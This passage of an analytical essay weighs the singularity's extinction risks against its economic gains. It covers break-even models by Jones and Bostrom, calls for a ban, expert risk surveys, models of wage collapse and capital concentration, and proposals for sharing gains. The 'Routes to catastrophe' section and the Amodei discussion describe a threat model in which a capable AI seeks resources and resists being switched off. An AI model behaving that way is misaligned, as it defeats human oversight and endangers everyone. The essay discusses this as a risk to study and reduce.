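The lists convey how much is at stake, but they give no amounts or probabilities, so nobody can base a decision on them. They also obscure how the benefits depend on avoiding the dangers. A machine will cure every disease only if it does what people want. Good included this condition in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile. A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the passage almost always drop the proviso, and Chalmers's quotation also stops just before it. Leaving it out makes Good's sentence read as a promise, although it depends on a condition that engineers still have to meet.

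### Routes to catastrophe

Writers usually have three dangers in mind. The first is that a machine pursues goals that differ from what its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine has more resources and isn't switched off, so a very capable system might work against the people who could stop it, even without hating them. The second is misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon. The third is conflict, such as states fighting over who will control the technology.

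A remedy for one danger can make another worse. A perfectly obedient machine would have no misaligned goals, but it would obey a terrorist or a dictator as readily as anyone else. Hawking and his co-authors similarly distinguished AI's short-term impact, which depends on who controls it, from its long-term impact, which depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

Dario Amodei, whose 2024 essay described the benefits of powerful AI, covered the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that Amodei discusses misalignment, misuse, concentration of power, disruption of work and unknown dangers, but still insists on pushing ahead. Amodei doubts the argument that AI would seek resources and resist being switched off because, in his experience, neat theories about AI behaviour often turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies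 that Amodei should give readers his specific reasons. Amodei's experience is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is certain, but if AI is so hard to predict, there is also reason to doubt that catastrophe is unlikely.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that success would multiply everyone's consumption by ten and that failure would kill everyone. What chance of failure would be worth accepting?

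The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Let *u*(*c*) be the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, with today's consumption equal to 1 and death worth 0. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *p*) · *u*(10) is greater than *u*(1). The break-even chance is therefore

*p* = 1 − *u*(1)/*u*(10).

We assume that a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, so *u*(1) = 5. We must also choose a value for relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

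| Relative risk aversion | Value of a year, *u*(*c*) | At ten times today's consumption | Break-even chance of extinction | Break-even if consumption became infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + ln *c* | 7.30 | 32% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 − 1/*c* | 5.90 | 15% | 17% |
| 3 | 5.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 5.495 | 9% | 9% |

With logarithmic utility, enough wealth could justify any risk short of certain death. With the higher values, a year of life can never be worth more than 6 or 5.5, however rich people become. A tenfold increase in wealth already brings the value of a year of life close to that limit, so even infinite wealth would justify hardly any more risk than a tenfold increase would.

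### Charles Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones built a fuller version of this calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). (He is not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research the previous section described.) Charles Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Economists usually infer such values from the extra pay that people want for slightly more dangerous jobs, but nobody has observed what price people would put on a 10% chance that everyone dies.

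In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. People should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing it then cancels out the 10% gain. With logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With relative risk aversion of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

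His other model has a single risk of extinction at the start, followed by either permanent growth of 10% a year or infinite consumption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. He also considers the case where AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
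|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If AI does not lengthen lives, the thresholds for relative risk aversion of 2 and 3 are well below those in the break-even calculation. This is mainly because people would get richer even without AI, so they have less to gain from it.

Longer lives change the result because extra years do not lose value as extra consumption does. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year in addition to the death rate. If each year is equally good, a life is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 of today's years without AI and 1/0.015 = 67 with it. That gain alone would justify a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, which is most of the 27 to 30% in the table. So for anyone fairly averse to risk, the case for a large gamble depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits. AI would also have to extend lives soon,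 which is uncertain because research on ageing is slow.

Caring more about the future does not necessarily make people more cautious. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at relative risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler example without this faster growth, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. Someone who counts all lives equally would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

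### Later instead of never

These calculations compare going ahead now with never going ahead. In the earlier case with relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 5 today and 5.9 after success. At a 10% risk, going ahead now is worth an average of 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.31 a year, which is better than the 5 from never going ahead. But if ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 5%, people who waited would have ten years worth 5 each, followed by years worth an average of 0.95 × 5.9 = 5.61. With future years discounted by 2% a year, that averages about 5.50, so going ahead in ten years is better than going ahead now or never.

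Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. In 'The AI Dilemma', Houlden (2024) added pauses to his model, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice for some input values.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that if humanity could settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds could run on computers. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, lowering the risk by one percentage point would, by his estimate, justify a delay of more than ten million years.

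Numbers this large can make almost any sacrifice seem reasonable. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a wallet containing $10 and promises to come back with a million dollars. If there is even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that he keeps his word, the promise is worth $100 on average, so the victim should apparently hand over the wallet. Naudé's remedies are to ignore tiny probabilities or to cap utility. His warning applies to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by 10²⁹ lives, but not to a 5 or 10% chance of extinction, which is too large to ignore.

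Bostrom also noted in 2003 that people who care only about those already alive have to balance speed against safety. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out that balance. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the risk that it kills everyone. That allows a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

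Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die each year from other causes, and there is an 80% chance that launching immediately would have given them long lives. That loss is also about two points, so the wait should be short. His exact calculation gives about eight months.

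| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% of what remains | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% of what remains | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

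The top row shows how much the results depend on the 1,400 years. Bostrom found that if people discount future years by 3% a year, they should never launch if the risk stays constant at 50% or more. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is again best at a 50% risk, but not at 80%.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year of life less than the one before, but only slightly. If future years are not discounted, his adjustment implies that someone would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, a bet few people would take.

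He advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, because researchers can study the actual system. But he warns that a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, chips might keep improving so that progress would be explosive when the pause ended, or a temporary pause might become permanent. He prefers that the leading company use its lead over competitors to work on safety, but he admits that this lead is now only a few months.

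Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's paper, mainly because it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did much to establish. Bostrom acknowledges that he has set them aside and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström also argues that most people would refuse the chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1% risk of apocalypse. He cites no survey, but Bostrom's own evidence doesn't refute the claim. Bostrom cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. These patients clearly wanted to go on living, which is a reason to want life extension but also a reason not to risk the years they had left.

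### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. They argue that developers cannot specify or check the goals these systems acquire in training, and that a mistake with a superintelligence would leave no second chance. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

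Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom about facts as well as values. In his basic model, people should never launch superintelligence if the risk stays at 99%. If safety research cut the remaining risk by a tenth each year, they should launch after about 16 years. To justify a ban that lasts for generations, Yudkowsky and Soares need the risk to be very high and fall very slowly, or they must give weight to people who are not yet alive.

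In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a shorter and more widely supported statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and control it, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon among the statement's supporters, and the institute's newsletter adds Susan Rice, Steve Wozniak and employees of the leading AI companies.

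People who disagree about the probability of extinction can all sign this statement, because it doesn't give a probability. It moves the burden of proof to the developers and makes the decision depend partly on public consent. But it doesn't define "broad consensus", which matters because the ban is close to permanent if a small minority of scientists can block agreement.

### How likely do experts think extinction is?

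In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Others were asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The first question already covers this possibility, so the second probability cannot be higher, and the wording or chance differences between the groups must have affected the answers.

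The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures in a 2022 tournament that asked about extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median AI expert said 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 0.38%. The two surveys are hard to compare because the tournament's question had a deadline and did not count disempowerment. Both took place before AI's mathematical results of 2026.

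If the true risk is about 5%, the decision is very close. That risk is well below the 15% from the simple break-even calculation, but it is right at the limit Jones finds acceptable if relative risk aversion is 2 and lives do not get longer, and more than twice his limit if risk aversion is 3. At 0.38%, going ahead passes all these tests, provided that waiting would not make it safer still.

Warnings from inside the companies have become more urgent since these surveys. Klainerman reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly warned in September 2026 that a race towards self-improving superintelligence risked human extinction. Colleagues at Anthropic supported the warning, and Amodei, the company's head, called for slower development of the most advanced models.

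Klainerman considers such predictions irresponsible. He compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where seventy years of work have produced many components but no self-sustaining cell. The comparison shows that having the parts does not guarantee a working whole. But AI researchers already have a process that produces better systems, with people doing the steps that machines can't, and chemists have nothing similar. Misuse and conflict are also possible without machines that can improve themselves unaided.

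The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the framing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which people took decades to adopt and kept under control. They think estimates of extinction risk have no sound basis because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They want governments to make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks, and they oppose restricting AI to a few developers because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

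The criticism of the risk estimates is fair, and it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A government that lets development continue is still acting as if the risk were acceptable, even if it names no figure. Slow adoption gives workers and regulators time to adjust, but it offers less protection against terrorists, who need only one copy of a dangerous system.

### Irreversible mistakes and other losses

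Averaging the risk can also hide the value of learning more about it. Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The average is 15.5%, just above the break-even point for relative risk aversion of 2, so by the simple calculation it is better never to launch. But if ten years of testing would reveal the true figure, testing first and launching only if the risk was 1% would be better than either launching now or never launching.

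Testing is valuable because people can end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary but cannot undo extinction. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model, finding that people should let the results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. He would add that delay is also irreversible for those who die while waiting.

Jones points out another omission in his model. It treats the certain death of 10% of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, since the survivors of the first disaster could raise children and rebuild. Anyone who gives weight to this should accept less risk than his tables allow.

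The calculations also include only two outcomes, success and death. The Future of Life Institute's list of dangers includes lost freedoms, lost dignity and lost control, which people could suffer even in long and prosperous lives. Suppose there were a 20% chance, besides the chance of extinction, that people survived and grew rich but lost so much else that they valued each year of life only half as much as they would after a success. With a tenfold rise in consumption and relative risk aversion of 2, the acceptable chance of extinction would fall from 15% to about 5%.

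The figure of one half is a guess, and economists have no good way to improve on it. They can study how much extra pay people demand for a more dangerous job, but there is no market for a say in how the world is run or for the ability to tell right from wrong. An average also doesn't show who receives the gains, so a tenfold rise in average consumption could leave many people no better off.

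## Who would gain and who would lose?

Suppose that AI raises output from 100 to 1,000, while the labour share, the part of total income paid to workers, falls from 60% to 3%. Suppose also that 90 of every 100 people live on wages and the other 10 own all the capital.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Income of the 90 workers | 60 | 30 |
| Income of the 10 owners | 40 | 970 |
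| Average per worker | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Average per owner | 4 | 97 |

"Humanity benefits" is true of total income, which has risen tenfold, but nine people in ten are poorer. The owners could easily compensate the workers. Giving up 30 of their 970, about 3%, would restore the workers' old income, and giving up 10% would raise the workers' income to 127, more than double what it was originally. But this helps the workers only if someone actually pays them.

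Most people belong to more than one group. A nurse with a pension, for example, earns wages, owns some capital and buys things. But the effects on each group differ enough to consider them separately.

| Group | Could gain from | Could lose from |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI, chips and other capital | A larger share of a larger output | Competition, or taxes and seizure |
| Workers | Higher pay while machines make their work more valuable | Lower pay once machines replace them |
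| Consumers | Cheaper goods and new medicines | Dearer land and energy, or too little income to buy anything |
| People in poor countries | Cheap expertise, such as medical advice | The end of growth based on cheap labour |
| Future people | Inherited wealth and knowledge | Being born without capital when wages are low |
| Enhanced or uploaded people | Longer lives and greater abilities | Competition from copies of themselves |
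| Machines with interests of their own | Lives worth living | Mistreatment, or poverty through overpopulation |

### Why wages can rise and then fall

A machine complements workers when it makes their work more valuable, and replaces them when it does the same work more cheaply. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how the first effect can give way to the second. In the model, production consists of many small tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a complexity limit that rises over time.

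Let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. If a unit of capital does as much as a worker on any automated task, one version of their equation for output is

*Y* = 1/(*s*²/*K* + (1 − *s*)²/*L*).

With ten units of capital for each worker, it gives these results.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
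| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, automation frees people to do more of the work that only they can do, which is valuable because everything else depends on it. Once more than 70% of tasks are automated, too many workers share the remaining tasks, and each extra worker adds less and less. At 91%, the remaining tasks are as well supplied with labour as the automated ones are with machines. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and wages have fallen by almost four-fifths from their peak, while output has risen by half.

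The table keeps the amount of capital fixed, but owners can build more machines, which makes workers scarce again and raises wages. Wages therefore depend on how quickly investment grows relative to automation. If machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain, then with Korinek and Suh's main figures, wages in the long run grow as follows.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Yearly growth in wages |
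|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to 9% a year, faster automation is good for workers. Above that, investment cannot keep up.

If no tasks are left that only humans can do, wages collapse however much people invest. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, this takes less than 20 years, and output then grows by 18% a year. By their equations, wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover after about nine years, once owners have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

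These results assume that people can produce more of every input except labour. Korinek and Suh also model an economy in which a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, earns 10% of income. Even if only 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, because the fixed resource limits how much capital is worth building. A society could keep wages up by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, but it would give up some output.

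### Two other models

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar rise and fall from a simpler model. Economic growth in his model is

*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*)/(1 − *β* − *γ*),

where *a* is the growth of general technology (1% a year), *h* is the growth of the human population (1.5%) and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall (34.7%, which halves them every two years). The other letters measure how much production depends on human labour (*α* = 0.25), ordinary capital (*β* = 0.5) and computers (*γ* = 0.02). These values give growth of 4.3% a year.

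Once machines can do any human job cheaply enough, the 0.25 weight on labour moves from people (*α*) to computers (*γ*). The economy then depends less on people, whose numbers grow slowly, and more on computers, which rapidly get cheaper. Growth becomes (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45% a year. Wages fall with the price of computers, halving every two years, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs.

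In Hanson's model, people who keep a fixed share of the capital can still become much richer, because their income from it grows with the economy. Whether people gain or lose then depends on what they own. Wages also rise again if customers insist on human service for some things. If *α* falls only to 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18, and wages grow along with output per person.

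The machines do less well. Hanson assumes their numbers grow as fast as the demand for labour, so consumption per machine falls even as total output rises rapidly. The same would apply to uploads (emulations of particular people's brains) if anyone could copy them freely, because an upload that lives on wages would compete with every copy of itself.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power grows without limit and that, with enough of it, computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which need not. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

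In both kinds of work, a wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Since computing power keeps growing and human labour does not, the share of income paid to workers falls toward zero. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a human brain performs, that share will be at most 3% once computers supply about 32 times as much computing as all human brains together.

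Restrepo says that much human work may not be important enough to automate, though Fortune (2026) reported him as saying this of most human work. If so, people would keep this work because their wages were too low to make automating it worthwhile, which would protect their jobs but not high pay.

Restrepo also concludes that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside the zone. He notes that this holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But workers in the zone would also have to outbid the AI economy for land, energy and tools. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the return on capital roughly triples, so workers could no longer afford the tools they once used. The opening example, in which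 workers' income halves, requires a shortage of this kind.

### Who owns the capital?

If income comes mainly from capital, who owns the capital matters more than wages do. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

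The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Automation may add little to the value of a cheap house, which does not help to make robots or chips. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and ordinary savers cannot easily invest in them. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

The main danger for poor countries is losing their way of catching up with rich ones. They have many workers who lack good equipment, so importing machines and know-how makes those workers much more productive. If machines can run without workers, companies have no reason to build factories where labour is cheap. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn only about 5% of world income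 and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

Young people and later generations face the same problem. Most people now begin with little capital and save some of their wages. If wages become negligible, someone who inherits nothing has almost no way to start building capital, and a family that spends its fortune may never recover it. Trammell and Patel assume full automation. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, stresses that their argument combines many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out.

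Even owners might benefit less than the output figures suggest. The essay *Ascended Economy?* describes a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, then sells batteries only to other automated companies. Mines could supply robot factories that supply mines, and output would grow without benefiting anyone. The essay concludes that this is unlikely except by accident, because somebody has to finance the first company and will want something in return.

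### Would competition spread the gains?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers received most of the rest. This is good evidence that the inventors of superintelligence would not necessarily keep all the gains. But Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital, which owners also earn. The makers of AI could therefore keep 2% of its value while owners in general received 97% of income.

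Lower prices help everyone who still has money to spend. The opening example measures income in goods, so it already accounts for lower prices. If instead a worker's money income halved, the effect would depend on what the worker buys. Someone who used to spend half their income on rent, and whose rent stayed the same, could buy as much as before only if everything else became free.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what AI companies can charge. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. But a free model still needs chips and electricity, and in Restrepo's economic model the income goes to whoever owns the computing power. Competition among AI models has not yet removed the profits from the hardware they run on. In November the chipmaker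 Nvidia reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

### What the figures for 2026 show

Most Americans who want work still have it. HRD America reported an unemployment rate of 4.0% in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, out of the well over a million people US employers lay off each month. The bank also estimated that data centre projects had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend.

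Layoff figures may miss much of AI's effect on jobs, because a company can also shrink by not hiring. In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attributed the gap to people never being hired, and named AI as a possible cause. If they are right, people looking for their first job have lost the most so far.

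AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than AI's measured effect on other businesses. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, equal to about 0.3% of American output. Census Bureau surveys found that a quarter of American businesses use AI. In a McKinsey survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

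Some of the burden falls on people who live near data centres. In November, American voters sided against the centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A data centre's neighbours share the local grid and water supply with it, while its owners and users may live anywhere. Most of the construction jobs end when the building is finished.

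These figures describe an economy in which people still do most of the work, not a singularity, and in the models, wages in such an economy are a poor guide to what comes later. In the table above, wages peak at 70% automation and then fall. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from low unemployment that workers are safe, or from a bad year for graduates that a collapse has begun. A more direct sign of a singularity would be capital that reproduces itself, with machines building more machines using hardly any human labour. Trammell discusses how to measure this in an interview with Forethought.

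### Ways of sharing the gains

Workers can bargain now because employers need them. If employers no longer needed them, a strike would achieve little, so any plan for sharing the gains would have to rely on something else, such as property, enforceable law or votes.

A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Suppose a company promises half of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, currently about $1.2 trillion. If it made $3 trillion in a year, it would give away $900 billion, about $110 for every person on Earth. The promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. It works only if courts can still enforce it against what might be the most powerful company in the world. The clause also pays nothing if the gains are spread over many companies that each stay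 below the threshold.

A tax on capital would reach those companies too. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour using taxes to pay for a basic income if all national income goes to owners. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing capital progressively, and large inheritances especially, but they warn that owners could move their investments abroad. An investor might have equal holdings in two countries when one raises its tax, and then put all new money in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the holdings in the lower-tax country would be twice as large as those in the higher-tax country after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this would take at most a year. Countries would need to agree on the tax, but each could grow very fast by breaking the agreement.

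Public ownership gives people a claim on the income before anyone has to tax it. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. *Ascended Economy?* mentions giving each citizen a few shares. A government would have to buy these assets while it could still afford them, and citizens would need some way to stop the assets' managers from keeping the income. If individuals held the shares, they might also need protection against selling them cheaply and leaving their children with nothing.

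A grant of computing power could be a fixed amount or a fixed percentage of the total. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level while the total keeps growing. A fixed amount would therefore pay a constant income that fell further behind the average, while the income from a fixed percentage would keep up with the economy. Either grant would have to include replacements, since chips wear out.

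*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) proposes criteria for judging such plans. One is universal benefit. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk from superintelligence, so she should also receive some of the benefits. Another is "epsilon-magnanimity", which requires that at least a tiny fraction of a vast output go to things many people value, such as ending poverty. When output is large enough, giving 0.1% instead of nothing matters far more than giving 10% instead of 1%.

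One example is an income of $40,000 a year for everyone, paid for with 5% of world output. World output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which means about six doublings. That would take about two centuries at the past rate of one doubling of output per person every 35 years, or nine years at the rate in Hanson's model. If output rose only tenfold, 5% would pay each person roughly $5,000 to $8,000 a year.

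People promised a small share of the benefits can still end up worse off than before. If the owners in the opening example gave the workers 1% of their income, the workers would have about 40 instead of 30, still well below their original 60.

Bostrom and colleagues also want continuity, meaning that the transition should not needlessly concentrate wealth or reshuffle it at random. They think it helps to agree on sharing early, while nobody knows who will win. Most people would rather have a secure income than a small chance of a fortune, so until the winners are known, even those who expect to do well have a reason to accept sharing as a form of insurance.

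If digital minds had moral status and could copy themselves at will, a basic income for everyone would soon run out, and a group could win elections by multiplying. But excluding them entirely might mean mistreating beings whose interests matter. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who creates a new mind should first set aside enough money to give it an adequate life.

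## Why is the question of who benefits often skipped?

Critics often complain that writers on the singularity promise wonderful things to "humanity" without saying which people will get them. To test whether this is true of a given text, a reader can ask whether it mentions people who might fare differently from one another, and whether it describes any way the benefits would reach them.

### What the best-known texts promise

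Good opened his 1965 paper with "the survival of man", a benefit that everyone alive would share. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes Good's prediction that the machines would "create social problems" but might also solve them. In Barrat's own summary, machines would meet all of man's needs after the intelligence explosion. Good claimed only that people would have nothing left that they needed to invent, and someone could still be unable to pay for a cure that already existed.

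Three years earlier, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) had been more specific. He expected that the machines would eliminate disease, causing overpopulation, and that their efficient robots would cause unemployment. He hoped the machines would suggest remedies. He also wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, but his reason was to prevent conflict between machines, not to share the benefits fairly. In the next piece in the same book, the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge did propose a way of sharing them. He thought being unemployed was harder than most jobs and should be paid accordingly, at a rate high enough that people would give up half of it to have a job.

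Vinge wrote in 1993 that productive work was increasingly limited to a shrinking elite, and that true technological unemployment would finally arrive. When he discussed raising human intelligence as an alternative to AI, he passed on a reviewer's warning that this would create "a rather sinister elite", but he took it as a warning about aggression. He reasoned that human minds evolved in deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person. The best he could ask for on behalf of unaltered people was "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

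In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil replies to the objection that only the rich will gain. He concedes that the rich will get new technologies first, but says that early versions are expensive and work badly, and that by the time the technologies work well, they cost almost nothing. Mobile phones have followed this pattern, but housing has not. Chalmers lists "an end to poverty" among the benefits but does not explain how poor people would gain. He then asks what place people could have after a singularity, and his options (extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration) are fates for humans in general.

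Amodei devotes one of the five main parts of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to poverty and economic development, and asks whether everyone will have access to the new medicine. He hopes that poor countries might grow by 20% a year, which would multiply their output sixfold in a decade. He is less confident about this than about the scientific discoveries, because economies depend heavily on human institutions.

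In his 2025 essay, Altman predicts that "we'll all get better stuff" and that whole classes of jobs will disappear. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want) and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* objects that the essay leaves out how the technology will be distributed and controlled. This objection is unfair as stated, since Altman names distribution as a goal, but he says little about how to achieve it.

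A year later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, went further. They reject a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and "most of the upside", and want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. But the following month Altman again spoke of the world as a single beneficiary. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as expecting superintelligence to be "awesome for the world".

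| Text | Good promised | Who receives it | Who bears the risk | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Survival, and no further need to invent | "Man" | "Man" | None, unless the machines find one |
| Vinge, 1993 | Immortality and a golden age | People who become superhuman | Everyone, and the unaltered most of all | The goodwill of the enhanced |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Longer lives and a merger with machines | "We", with the rich first | Everyone | Falling prices |
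| Chalmers, 2010 | Cures, scientific advances, an end to poverty | Nobody in particular | The human race | None |
| Amodei, 2024 | Health and economic growth | Everyone, with poor countries treated separately | Everyone, with poor countries likeliest to miss the gains | Cheap treatments, faster growth and deliberate effort |
| Altman, 2025 | Discoveries and "better stuff" | "We all" | Everyone, and workers whose jobs vanish | Cheap access and unspecified new policies |
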